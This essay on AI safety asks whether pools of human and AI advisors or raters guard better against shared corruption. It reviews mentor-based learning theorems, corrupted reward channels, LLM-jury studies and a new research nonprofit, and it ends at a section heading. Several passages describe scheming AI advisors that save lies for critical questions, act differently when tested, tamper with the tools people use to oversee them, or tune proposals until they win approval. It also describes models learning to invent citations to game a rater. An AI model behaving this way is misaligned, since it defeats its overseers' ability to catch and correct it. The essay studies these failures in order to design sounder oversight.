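# Mixing human and AI advisors as a safeguard against shared corruption

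## Advisors, corruption and the question of mixing

Some designs for safe AI have a system consult advisors before it takes a risky step, and others train a system on the verdicts of judges. Both depend heavily on the quality of the advice. Suppose that an AI agent looks after a company's servers and is running out of disk space. It finds a large folder named "tmp_archive", cannot tell whether deleting it is safe, and asks three advisors. All three are copies or close relatives of one AI model, which learned from thousands of pages of documentation that folders with such names hold temporary files. All three approve, and the agent deletes the folder, which held the only copy of last year's accounts.

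Those three approvals carried about as much information as one. A human bookkeeper in one of the three seats might have recognised the folder, but might also have had no idea what it was, seen two confident approvals already on the screen, and clicked yes.

An advisor is a person or AI system whose judgment another system or its designers rely on. The pool is all the advisors consulted on a question, and a mixed pool contains both people and AI systems. An advisor is corrupt when nobody can rely on the advice, whether the advisor has been bribed or is honest but wrong.

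### Mentors and raters

The question of whom to put in the pool of advisors comes up in two settings. In one, an agent acts for itself most of the time and hands control to an advisor, called a mentor, when it is unsure. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the examples of a doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take the wheel of a robotic vehicle in an emergency.

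*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of why an agent might need a mentor. The agent can press one of two buttons. Button a gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing. Button b sends the agent to a state where it gets 0 forever, whatever it does next, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second world, the two buttons are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by pressing a button, and in one of the two worlds that press traps it. No learning algorithm can therefore do well in both worlds without knowledge from outside.

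In the other setting, the advisor never takes control but rates what an AI system has written or done, and developers use the ratings to train, evaluate or monitor the system. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studies a typical case, in which raters decided whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Bad advice does its damage more slowly here, because no single rating can delete a folder. But if raters keep rewarding answers that merely look good, training will produce a model that gives such answers.

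Rating can also be much harder than mentoring, because a mentor only needs to know one safe thing to do, while a rater needs to recognise a bad action when somebody else takes it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a sequence of actions leading to disaster may be too complicated for a mentor to stumble upon, so one could trust the mentor never to carry it out, but the mentor may still fail to recognise it. The bookkeeper who is asked to approve a deletion is working as a rater and may well get it wrong. If they had been asked to free up the disk space themselves, they would probably have deleted something they recognised.

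### What the mentor theorems assume about the mentor

Several researchers have proved that an agent can do about as well as its mentor, or better, while asking for help less and less often. Their theorems differ in what they require of the mentor and where they put that requirement.

Cohen and Hutter define a pessimistic agent. It assigns probabilities to many models of the world and takes the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share β of its belief, say 95 percent. Then it picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. If β is high enough, then for any given unprecedented event, those models include one in which the event brings zero reward forever after, so the agent steers away from such events. The mentor chooses the action when every plan looks worthless in the worst case, or when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better.

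The theorems assume almost nothing about this mentor except that its policy is among the countably many that the agent considers possible. For any event that has never happened and that a program could detect within certain limits of time and memory, the probability that the agent is the first to cause it goes to zero as β approaches 1. The mentor may still cause it, so ruling out a catastrophe requires a further assumption, not proved by the theorems, that the mentor will not cause one. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) relies on the same assumption for an agent that can have several mentors, human or AI.

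Kosoy's theorem explicitly assumes that the advisor is "ε-sane", meaning that in every state it takes only actions that avoid traps and, with probability greater than ε, takes one that is optimal in the long run. Since ε can be small, the advisor can be mediocre as long as it is safe. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It acts alone only if the advisor might have taken the same action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. In the two-button worlds, the agent needs to delegate only once, because a sane advisor presses the harmless button and the agent sees which one it was.

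The savings are large. An agent with a discount factor γ close to 1 plans over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. Kosoy's bound on the total loss grows as that number to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as its fourth root. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants that can be large.

The same mechanism makes a corrupt advisor dangerous, because the agent treats "the advisor might do this" as evidence that "this is safe". If the advisor takes a disastrous action, the failure is immediate and final. If the harm is slower to show, the agent may learn that the action is safe and keep acting on that mistake long after it has stopped consulting the advisor.

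Plaut, Zhu and Russell take the mentor as the yardstick. Let μₜ be the chance of getting through step t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance of getting through the whole run, and the agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's product and its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{agent's action})$$

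They prove that the expected regret goes to zero as the run gets longer, while queries to the mentor become rare. They assume that the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in a standard sense, and that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The mentor does not have to be optimal. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in general, again measuring performance against the mentor's. They note that Kosoy's agent can do better than a suboptimal advisor, under the stronger assumption that the advisor is always safe.

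When regret is measured against a mentor, an agent can have zero regret and still be likely to end in catastrophe, because it only has to match the mentor's record. A mentor who runs a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe at each step has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand steps, and that chance approaches zero over longer runs.

This mathematics does not depend on whether the mentor is a human or a machine. Cohen and Hutter allow "a human or some known-safe policy", so the designer can choose. A designer who does not fully trust any one candidate will naturally think of using several and hoping that they are not all corrupt.

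### How many have to be honest

That hope has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is the one-honest condition, the assumption that at least one advisor in the pool is honest and competent. Suppose the server agent may delete the folder only if all three advisors agree. A bookkeeper who knows what the folder contains can then save it, whatever the two AI advisors answer. But the condition does not identify the honest and competent advisor, so it is useful only where a single dissenter can stop the action, and not under a majority vote, where the two AI advisors could outvote the bookkeeper.

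The strong form is the honest majority, the assumption that more than half of the pool is honest and competent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives an example in which an agent tries to learn the true reward of a state from several observations, some of which may be corrupt. If at most q of them can be wrong and the agent has more than 2q, a majority vote gives the right answer, because the correct observations all agree and outnumber the rest. The agent needs three observations if one may be wrong, and five if two may be. The proof also covers an agent with a single source that it knows to be safe. That agent needs no vote because it knows which source to believe, but the one-honest condition doesn't provide that knowledge.

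The voting argument depends on q. An engineer who sets q to 1 for three advisors assumes that at most one of them will be corrupt on any given question. If the three are copies of one model, the number of corrupt advisors on a hard question is more likely to be zero or three.

### Corruption of one advisor and of all

An advisor can become corrupt in at least three ways. The three AI advisors in the server case made an honest error. They gave their best judgment, but it was bad.

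Manipulation is different because somebody else causes the failure. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2017 post in which Kosoy first worked out the delegation idea, lists ways this could happen when the advisor is a human operator. Something might sabotage the channel that carries the operator's data to the AI, manipulate the operator, or replace the operator with another entity. The AI itself could do this if interfering with the operator is an easier way to get reward than doing the job.

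In deliberate deception, the advisor knows the right answer but gives a wrong one to serve some purpose. A person might do this for money or out of a grudge. An AI advisor might do it if training had left it with goals its developers never intended. Copies in a pool would not need to conspire to deceive, since each would have the same goal and could arrive at the same lie independently.

The remedy depends on which of the three is at work. Better training should reduce honest error, but it will do little about a tampered channel and could make a deceptive advisor harder to catch.

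Any of them can also affect several advisors at once through a single cause, such as common training data or a common manipulator. This is shared corruption, and Kosoy's "corrupt states" are the clearest formal model of it. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, also from 2017, a corrupt state is one in which the advisor and the reward signal both stop being reliable. An ordinary bad state gives low reward, so the agent can tell that something is wrong. In a corrupt state, the reward may be excellent and the advisor may approve of everything, and the agent has no third source to check them against.

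Kosoy has the agent treat every state that might be corrupt as a trap with zero reward and rely on the advisor, while the advisor is still uncorrupted, to avoid those states. In the earlier post, the advisor has to act as if the agent would do the worst possible thing from the moment corruption occurred, a requirement Kosoy calls "much too strong". The later post relaxes this requirement, but Kosoy still calls the result unrealistic for humans because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe.

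If a corrupt state corrupts every advisor in it, ten advisors are no better than one. Adding advisors also has limited value when they share only some of their errors. Suppose three advisors are each wrong on one question in ten. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on one question in a thousand. If half of each advisor's errors come from a cause that affects all of them at once, all three are wrong together on at least one question in twenty, and expanding the pool to three hundred similar advisors does not bring the rate below that.

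Jain and colleagues' fact-checking work shows something like this floor. For each sentence, their AI rater drew fifty samples from one model and took the most common verdict, which amounts to polling fifty copies. On the 1,638 sentences where more than 62 percent of the usable samples agreed, the accuracies they report imply the verdict was still wrong nearly 8 percent of the time. Another fifty samples would mostly have repeated the same mistakes.

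The safeguard therefore depends on whether whatever corrupts one advisor leaves another uncorrupted. Let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be the sets of situations in which each of three advisors is corrupt. The one-honest condition fails exactly where all three sets overlap. For copies of one model, the overlap is nearly as large as each set. Adding a person can only shrink the overlap, and only by the situations in which the person stays uncorrupted while the AI systems fail. The bookkeeper has the advantage of never having trained on the misleading documentation, but they can still be persuaded, perhaps by the same agent that misled the other advisors.

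There are three views on how much a person adds. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in December 2024 that people and AI systems have complementary strengths, so combining their judgments should work better than relying on either alone. Others would rely only on AI advisors, provided they differ enough from one another. Still others would let AI systems assist but keep people as the final judges. Which view is right depends on the decision rule that combines the advice, whether people and AI systems make different mistakes, what people can judge when a task is beyond their ability, how much AI systems sway the people beside them, and how much weight to give advisors of unequal skill.

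## The case for adding people to a pool of AI advisors

One can support a mixed pool without believing that people judge better than AI systems. Jain and colleagues found that their AI rater judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people. They still expect developers to need people in the loop to build superhuman AI safely, for reasons of abilities, values and trust.

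### Abilities, values and trust

AI ability is uneven, so a system may outperform people in a field overall and still fail on particular problems in it. A designer who can spot those problems, for instance by the system's low confidence, can hand them to a person. Jain and colleagues write only that people may continue to have some knowledge and skills that AI systems lack.

They also argue that people could still help even if they fell behind AI on average in every area. Their argument concerns reward hacking, in which a model in training finds outputs that score well without being good. Suppose that a model trains against a single AI rater that tends to accept any claim with a neatly formatted citation. Over a huge number of answers, training reinforces whatever scores well, and the model eventually starts inventing citations. If some of the answers also go to a person who looks citations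 up, the model starts to lose points for inventing them. The person will have weaknesses too, perhaps for a friendly tone, but an answer now has to get past both raters, and fewer tricks will work on both than on one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Jain also worked on, adds that AI overseers may have the same blind spots as the systems they watch.

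The argument about values starts from Jain and colleagues' claim that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. Values also keep changing, so the researchers think an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them.

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, objected to this when Bridgers and colleagues first posted the argument online, pointing out that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. Bridgers and colleagues conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word. They argued instead that people are the source of information about human values, however hard it may be to get that information out of them. People who are short of time or have bad incentives can be wrong about what they value. But if nobody would endorse an action even under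 the best conditions, it is not in line with human values.

Steiner also objected that a committee of people is a physical system, so a sufficiently good AI could predict the committee's decision and act on that prediction without the committee ever meeting. Bridgers and colleagues replied that checking whether the predictions were accurate would still take human input. That seems right, but it justifies a much smaller role than a seat in the pool, since people could check the predictions every few months and stay out of individual decisions. Jain and colleagues accept a similar role for people. They write that even if developers moved entirely to AI raters, people could still provide training data for those raters, test them and write the rules they follow.

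The third reason is that AI systems might learn to scheme, that is, to secretly work against the people they are supposed to serve, and could then sabotage the rating process. Jain and colleagues admit that people scheme too, but argue that societies have far more experience of trusting people with critical decisions and of guarding those decisions against bad actors. A company knows how to check a bookkeeper's references, stop the bookkeeper from approving their own payments and bring in an auditor, but it has very little practice at applying similar safeguards to an AI rater.

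The most direct reason to add people to the pool is that AI advisors may not be trustworthy. Any advantage people have in ability may disappear with the next model, and people can supply values without being in the pool. But a scheming AI advisor can save its false advice for the one question where it matters, so someone else has to look at that question too. That person can be a worse judge on average, as long as they don't fail on the same occasions as the AI.

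### A layer of trusted people

Rishub Jain left Google DeepMind in May 2026 to work on this full time and started Sampura Research, a nonprofit in London. Goodtech's *Laisser l'IA contrôler l'IA est une illusion selon des ex-Googlers* (2026) names the other founders as Alex Adams and Joshua Jacob, who used to lead human data engineering at DeepMind. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder in San Francisco, is backing Sampura with about $11 million, of which $7 million is for the first year and the rest is a pledge.

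Sampura plans to spend its first six months building better "judges". It uses the term for any person, AI system or combination of the two that assesses whether an AI behaved correctly and in line with human values, in a conversation or over a longer task. A leaderboard will compare Sampura's hybrid judges with human reviewers and with judges built only from AI models. One possible hybrid would refer cases to a person when the AI's confidence is low. After that, the founders want the judges to be used to train, evaluate and monitor frontier models, perhaps after trials with independent evaluators.

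The founders say that most researchers in their field recognise that people matter but use language models in place of human judges in their experiments. Models are cheaper and faster, and many researchers expect people to matter less as AI improves. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) presents the project as a response to companies that use AI to oversee AI, and cites studies suggesting that AI can already outperform people at spotting vulnerabilities in models. Jain and Jacob accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI but don't want to assume it from the start.

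The safety argument for adding people is that oversight by trusted humans adds a layer of defence whose failures are uncorrelated with those of the AI advisors. The idea comes from defence in depth, the practice of stacking several imperfect protections in the hope that at least one holds. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes and point out that stacking helps only to the extent that the protections don't fail together.

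Jain and colleagues describe the errors of people and AI as "not entirely correlated", which is a weaker claim than "uncorrelated". Those were also honest errors about facts. Nobody was trying to bribe the raters, and the AI rater had no reason to lie. The human raters were strangers recruited online, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a carefully chosen, trusted person would fail.

### Which causes can strike both kinds of advisor

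The usual causes of failure do look different for AI systems and for people.

| Failure | AI advisors | People | Could one cause strike both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Gaps and errors in shared training data | Lack of expertise, or of time to look things up | Yes, if both rely on the same false document |
| Prejudice | Patterns in human writing; choices of a shared developer | Common prejudices of a culture or profession | Yes, because AI systems learn from what people write |
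| Carelessness | A shared lean towards approving | Fatigue, boredom | Seldom, unless both face the same flood of work |
| Attack | One exploit that works on every copy | Bribes, threats, pressure from a manager | Yes, if one false story convinces both |
| Deception | One hidden goal in every copy, or coordination between systems | Greed, a grudge | Yes, if an AI system recruits or misleads the person |

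AI advisors tend to fail together because so many of them are nearly identical. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models are not capable of dangerous scheming. It lists the risk of a common failure across many instances with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) among the differences between AI systems and human staff. An attacker who finds a text that fools one copy can quickly use it on all of them. Someone trying to corrupt three human bookkeepers has to bribe each one separately, and any of them may go to the police.

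Using more AI judges did not help much in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where a panel of nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. Better methods of combining their votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap. AI judges can also lean towards approving bad outputs. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes judges that recognised more than 96 percent of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25 percent of incorrect ones. Such a judge is at most a third more likely to approve a correct output than an incorrect one, so its approval is very weak evidence that an output is safe.

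Human advisors can be unreliable in their own ways. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, studied public websites where visitors vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. They found that the rankings became unreliable if just 10 percent of the votes came from people who didn't care or were acting in bad faith. People also learn from the same textbooks and copy one another's habits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, grants that human teams working separately make correlated mistakes.

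But a mixed pool can work even if people resemble one another, as long as they differ from the AI systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that they do, because people and AI systems learn by different processes, from different data and towards different objectives. Its evidence includes adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that reliably defeat AI classifiers. They measurably affect people only under severe time limits, and even then much less. This is decent evidence that an attack designed for machines will often fail on people, but weaker evidence about an attack designed to work on both, such as a plausible false story.

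Several causes could corrupt both human and AI advisors without being designed to. AI systems learn from human writing, so if most doctors believe a medical myth, an AI advisor has probably learned it too. In the server case, the bookkeeper who doesn't recognise "tmp_archive" may look it up in the same documentation that misled the models.

Shared instructions can also corrupt the judgment of both people and AI advisors. Sampura's founders acknowledge that even a perfect judge may work from a specification that is wrong or incomplete. If a company's rating guide favors confident answers, the people and the AI raters who follow it will reward the same overconfidence.

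People also depend on tools to see what an AI system is doing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns of a circular dependence if AI systems help to build the monitors, evaluators and logs that people use to oversee AI. A bookkeeper who checks the folder through a file browser that the agent has modified may see an empty folder. The review adds that economic incentives favour weaker oversight. A company in a hurry could easily choose a lenient AI advisor and also give the human advisor only ten seconds per decision.

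A designer can weaken some of these links by giving the bookkeeper a separate, read-only connection to the server and a manager who gains nothing from a quick approval. A prejudice that nearly everybody holds is much harder to counter.

### Richer sources for a corrupted reward

In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues made a related argument mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. One of the paper's examples is a household robot whose reward sensor shorts out under the shower, so that the robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a situation only by being in it, so all the robot's information about the shower's reward comes from the sensor that the shower has broken.

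Everitt and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an agent moved around a small grid with one corrupt square. A standard learning algorithm settled on that square. It observed an average reward of 0.92, while the true average was about 0.01.

Making the agent suspicious of its rewards does not solve the problem. If any pattern of corruption is possible, a robot that suspects the reward in the shower has just as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes. Every agent's worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is then at least half the largest possible loss.

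Decoupled feedback, as Everitt and colleagues call it, helps by letting the agent learn about one situation while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. In both states, the agent receives a report that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The report must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent gets only one reading per state, 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Either reading could be corrupt, so three of the four possible combinations of true rewards remain open.

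Everitt and colleagues consider three richer sources of information. An agent can watch an expert act, learn values from stories, or get a careful human evaluation of a situation. Watching an expert helps least, because the expert's choice gives information only about states the expert could easily reach. Stories can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere, and a supervisor can evaluate the shower while the robot is safely back in the lab. They conclude that agents drawing on several kinds of evidence are likely to be the safest.

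All three sources come from people, so the paper partly supports a mixed pool. However, its majority-vote proof would work equally well if every source were a machine, and it applies better to broken sensors than to bad judgment. A sensor fault depends on where the robot is, so the robot can avoid it by asking from another room, such as the kitchen. A supervisor with a mistaken belief about showers will give the same wrong answer in every room, and Everitt and colleagues suggest analysing errors of that kind under different assumptions.

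### How a worse advisor can make the pool safer

Suppose that on 5 percent of questions something corrupts every AI advisor at once, as the documentation did in the server case. On the remaining questions, each AI advisor is corrupt 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a pool of three AI advisors contains nobody honest and competent is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05^3 \approx 0.0501$$

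or about 5.0 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the common cause. The three advisors fail separately on the same question only about once in 8,400 questions, so making them flawless on everything except the common cause would barely change the total. Engineers know this pattern well. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, applies similar arithmetic to two protective barriers and finds that even a comparatively small common cause can dominate the risk that both fail.

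Now give one of the three seats to a bookkeeper who is corrupt 20 percent of the time, for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI systems. The chance that nobody is honest and competent becomes

$$0.2 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05^2) \approx 0.0105$$

or about 1.0 percent. Each AI advisor is corrupt on 9.75 percent of questions in total, so the bookkeeper is about twice as unreliable as the advisor they replaced, and yet the pool fails only about a fifth as often. The bookkeeper's mistakes matter only on the rare questions where both AI advisors are also corrupt. By the same arithmetic, even a bookkeeper who was corrupt 95 percent of the time would make the pool very slightly safer.

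The result depends heavily on independence. Let s be the chance that the bookkeeper is corrupt on a question where the common cause has struck the AI advisors, and keep the chance at 20 percent on all other questions. The pool then fails with probability

$$0.05\,s + 0.95 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.05\,s + 0.0005$$

If s is 20 percent, the pool fails on 1.0 percent of questions, as before. If s is 50 percent, perhaps because the bookkeeper often consults the same documentation, it fails on 2.5 percent. If the common cause always reaches the bookkeeper, it fails on 5.05 percent, slightly more than with three AI advisors.

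A test of the bookkeeper's accuracy could easily miss the difference. As s goes from 20 to 50 percent, the bookkeeper's overall rate of corruption rises only from 20 to 21.5 percent, while the pool's failure rate more than doubles. A designer therefore needs to know which questions the bookkeeper gets wrong, and especially how they do on the ones that fool the AI advisors.

The calculation also assumes that one honest and competent member is enough, so that a single objection from the bookkeeper stops the deletion. That objection has to arrive in time. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* points out that a fully independent barrier can still give too little protection if it acts too late. If the agent deletes the folder on Friday night, a bookkeeper who reads the request on Monday morning is too late to stop it.

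## The case for AI advisors alone, and the case for people as final judges

The bookkeeper made the pool safer by failing on different questions from the AI advisors. An AI advisor whose failures were just as independent would make the pool equally safe, and it would also be available to read the request on Friday night.

Human rating also takes a lot of time. Jain and colleagues recruited people for 800 hours of rating to cover 1,918 sentences, with several ratings for each. Even their majority vote was right on only 80.6 percent of the sentences, about seven points below the AI rater. Xu and colleagues want to combine people with AI, but they accept that unaided human oversight is hard to scale and that AI often outperforms it.

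*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, goes much further, arguing that as AI systems become more capable, refusing to defer to them becomes uncompetitive and eventually infeasible. Systems about as capable as the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people, so a pool that waited for a human vote would delay all the work that depended on its decision. People would still control long-run questions of value, such as how Earth should be governed. But the plan needs AI systems that aren't scheming, and the post mostly assumes that somebody has dealt with scheming separately, which removes the most direct reason for putting a person in the pool.

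### Variety without people

Supporters of AI-only pools look for variety among the models instead. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this by replacing one large AI judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed the large judge at less than a seventh of the cost and was less biased towards its own models' answers.

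Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, used AI judges to screen database queries written by other AI models. They formed every possible committee from six models made by OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and accepted a query only if every member judged it correct. Some single judges accepted nearly all the good queries but also more than 60 percent of the bad ones. Committees of four or five accepted far fewer bad queries but also rejected more good ones. The best committees often contained the two strongest models, both from OpenAI, so the benefit didn't come simply from mixing developers.

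*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* by Li, Yu and Li (2026) provides better evidence for variety. The 32 judges were worth only a handful of independent ones, but the choice of judges mattered. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, all ranked in the top six for accuracy, with judges ranked 15th or lower. Even so, the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and their diversity, on the researchers' measure, rose by 25 to 56 percent. The strong judges had been duplicating one another, so a weaker AI judge can improve a panel for the same reason that the bookkeeper did, although the researchers needed human labels to find the right swaps.

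A designer can also vary what the advisors see and do. In the server case, one AI advisor could read the documentation, another could open the files in the folder, and a third could argue against every deletion. The advisor that opened the files would probably have found the accounts, even if it was a copy of the other two. This approach is promising and easy to set up, but it wouldn't protect against a hidden goal that all three copies shared.

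### AI juries and doctors

Some of the best results for AI-only pools come from medicine. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, had pairs of senior specialists diagnose 300 cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg. A jury of three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored other AI models' diagnoses against the specialists' diagnoses. The jury's scores were closer to the specialists' scores than a second human panel's were. More senior doctors reviewed 20 cases on which the specialists and the AI models disagreed most, and their verdicts suggested that the models had done better than the specialists.

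In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk to patients, an AI jury came within one point of clinicians' scores 79 to 93 percent of the time, depending on what was being scored. Clinicians came that close to one another 63 to 93 percent of the time. The jury was also stricter about safety than the clinicians were, by nearly a point on average.

Other juries did much worse. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), the average correlation between a jury's rankings and those of specialists was −0.067, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. One member, GPT-5.5, tended to favour its own answers, and each of the other two models did better alone than the jury. A jury in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) agreed with the human consensus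 about as well as its best single member, so the only benefit of the extra members was avoiding the risk of picking the worst one. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 answers, so even perfect agreement among them would not have shown that they were right.

All of these studies use doctors' judgments as the correct answers, and Bassett and colleagues also used the specialists' ratings to calibrate their jury. The good results therefore support AI juries that people have already checked on similar cases. They don't show that a pool can do without people. Ullah and Serwadda relied less on human opinion. They ran each query on ten databases and compared its output with the output of a query a person had written. Few of the questions that a safety pool faces can be tested so clearly.

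### Predicting the committee

Even if AI juries judge facts well, somebody has to supply the values. In a comment on the post by Bridgers and colleagues, Charlie Steiner suggests predicting what a human committee would decide instead of convening one. That would let an AI-only pool supply the values as well.

Steiner also thinks that relying on a real committee makes things worse, because giving control to physical people exposes it to manipulation. On this view, control would be safer inside the logic of the AI's own decision-making.

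Sophie Bridgers, replying for the team, had proposed improving human input. Carefully chosen people would deliberate over a series of questions, an AI would turn their answers into draft rules, and the people and the AI would then criticise each other's reasoning. Steiner thought this plan was doomed, because people's conclusions shift with what they happen to have read, and the snap judgments it filters out may be part of what matters to them. Steiner would rather have AI learn a notion of human values that is robust to this inconsistency.

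Bridgers wanted people to keep checking the AI in case it drifted, and warned that an AI that can detect tests could behave well during them and differently afterwards. Bridgers was also wary of "AI paternalism", in which the AI treats its own judgment as best and ignores people who disagree. But Bridgers was mainly discussing training, evaluation and monitoring, and did not insist on a person in every live decision.

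Steiner is right that a perfect prediction of a committee would make the meeting redundant, but a prediction is only as trustworthy as the predictor, and designers want a pool of advisors because they don't fully trust the AI. A model needs the bookkeeper's knowledge to predict the bookkeeper's answer. In the server case, the company needed the real bookkeeper because the model lacked the information that the folder held the accounts, and so would have wrongly predicted that the bookkeeper would approve the deletion.

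Checking the predictions helps with common errors like this, but not with rare lies. Suppose people compare 300 randomly chosen predictions with a real committee's verdicts and find no mistakes. They can be fairly confident that the AI is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if the AI lies about one decision in a million, the chance that the 300 include a lie is only about 0.03 percent.

Steiner's point about manipulation is also only partly right. Nobody can bribe or threaten a predicted committee. But an AI that predicts the committee well and seeks its approval can test a million wordings of a proposal on the prediction and keep one that gets a yes. That wording would also work on the real committee, so replacing the committee with a prediction gives no protection against persuasion.

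### People as final judges

Other researchers think AI advisors should inform people, who should make the final decision rather than cast one vote among several. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described the aim as human supervision that scales with the model's abilities, with AI helping raters spot flaws. In debate, one of the best-known proposals of this kind, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the person has to follow the argument but doesn't have to find every flaw alone.

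When Sampura announced its plans, one commenter found it strange that the founders presented their emphasis on human oversight as distinctive, since scaling human oversight was the basic premise of the field. The commenter guessed that the real difference was Sampura's willingness to pay for experiments with people. That is one difference, but a mixed pool of human and AI advisors also differs in structure from a human judge with AI advisors.

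On the earlier figures, a pool of two AI advisors and an independent bookkeeper, each with a veto, lets through about 1 percent of the deletions that should be stopped.

Now let the bookkeeper make the final decision. If they ignore the advisors, 20 percent of the bad deletions get through. If they follow the advisors whenever the two agree, and otherwise use their own judgment, the figure is

$$0.0524 + 0.0903 \times 0.2 \approx 0.070$$

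or 7 percent. The first term is the chance that both AI advisors are corrupt. The second is the chance that only one of them is and the bookkeeper sides with it. To do as well as the veto, the bookkeeper would have to recognise the right advisor whenever there was one, and also overrule both when both were wrong.

The final judge is therefore a single point of failure. Anyone who wants a bad deletion approved needs to corrupt only that person, and good advice from the AI systems doesn't help if the judge rejects it.

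In return, it is clear who is accountable. If the accounts disappear, the company can ask the bookkeeper why they approved the deletion. After a vote of three, each voter can blame the other two, and it is hard to say what it would mean to hold an AI advisor responsible. The law may also matter. Jain and colleagues note that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for effective human oversight.

But a person's final decision can become a formality. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study led by Sampura's Rishub Jain, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", but that the person at the end of the chain is fast becoming the weak link. In one of their methods, an AI splits a task into parts, fills in the answers it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. On a set of questions about culture, the AI filled in 96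 percent of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5 percent of sessions. People still made the final decision, but mostly by reviewing the AI's answers.

### Tests for specific uses

Sarah Myers West, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group, has a different objection to Sampura's plan. She thinks the industry already relies too heavily on general benchmarks and wants safety researchers to design evaluations for the particular ways people use AI. Similarly, medical researchers test whether a drug is safe for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, rather than whether it is safe in general.

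Shi and colleagues' results give this objection some support. People were right relatively often where the AI was wrong on tasks about deceptive AI, but on tasks about bias and fairness, the AI was often right where people were wrong. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on the bias tasks but lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions. A hospital or a bank would learn very little about which advisors to use from an average over all of these.

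The comparison with drugs is limited. A drug has a known purpose, but developers have to train a general-purpose model before anyone knows everything people will do with it, so they need some kind of general judge for training. Once a company has a specific use in mind, though, it can test the model for that use.

For the server agent, the test could start with harmful deletion requests that had each fooled at least one AI model. Supporters of an AI-only pool would have to show that nearly every request drew an objection from at least one other AI advisor, even when researchers had secretly trained several advisors to lie. Supporters of human final judges would have to show that bookkeepers who had read the AI's advice still refused the deletions it wrongly recommended, quickly enough to be useful. If the bookkeepers refused those deletions only when they hadn't seen the advice, it would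 be better to give them a separate vote.

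## How the decision rule settles whether a mixed pool is safer

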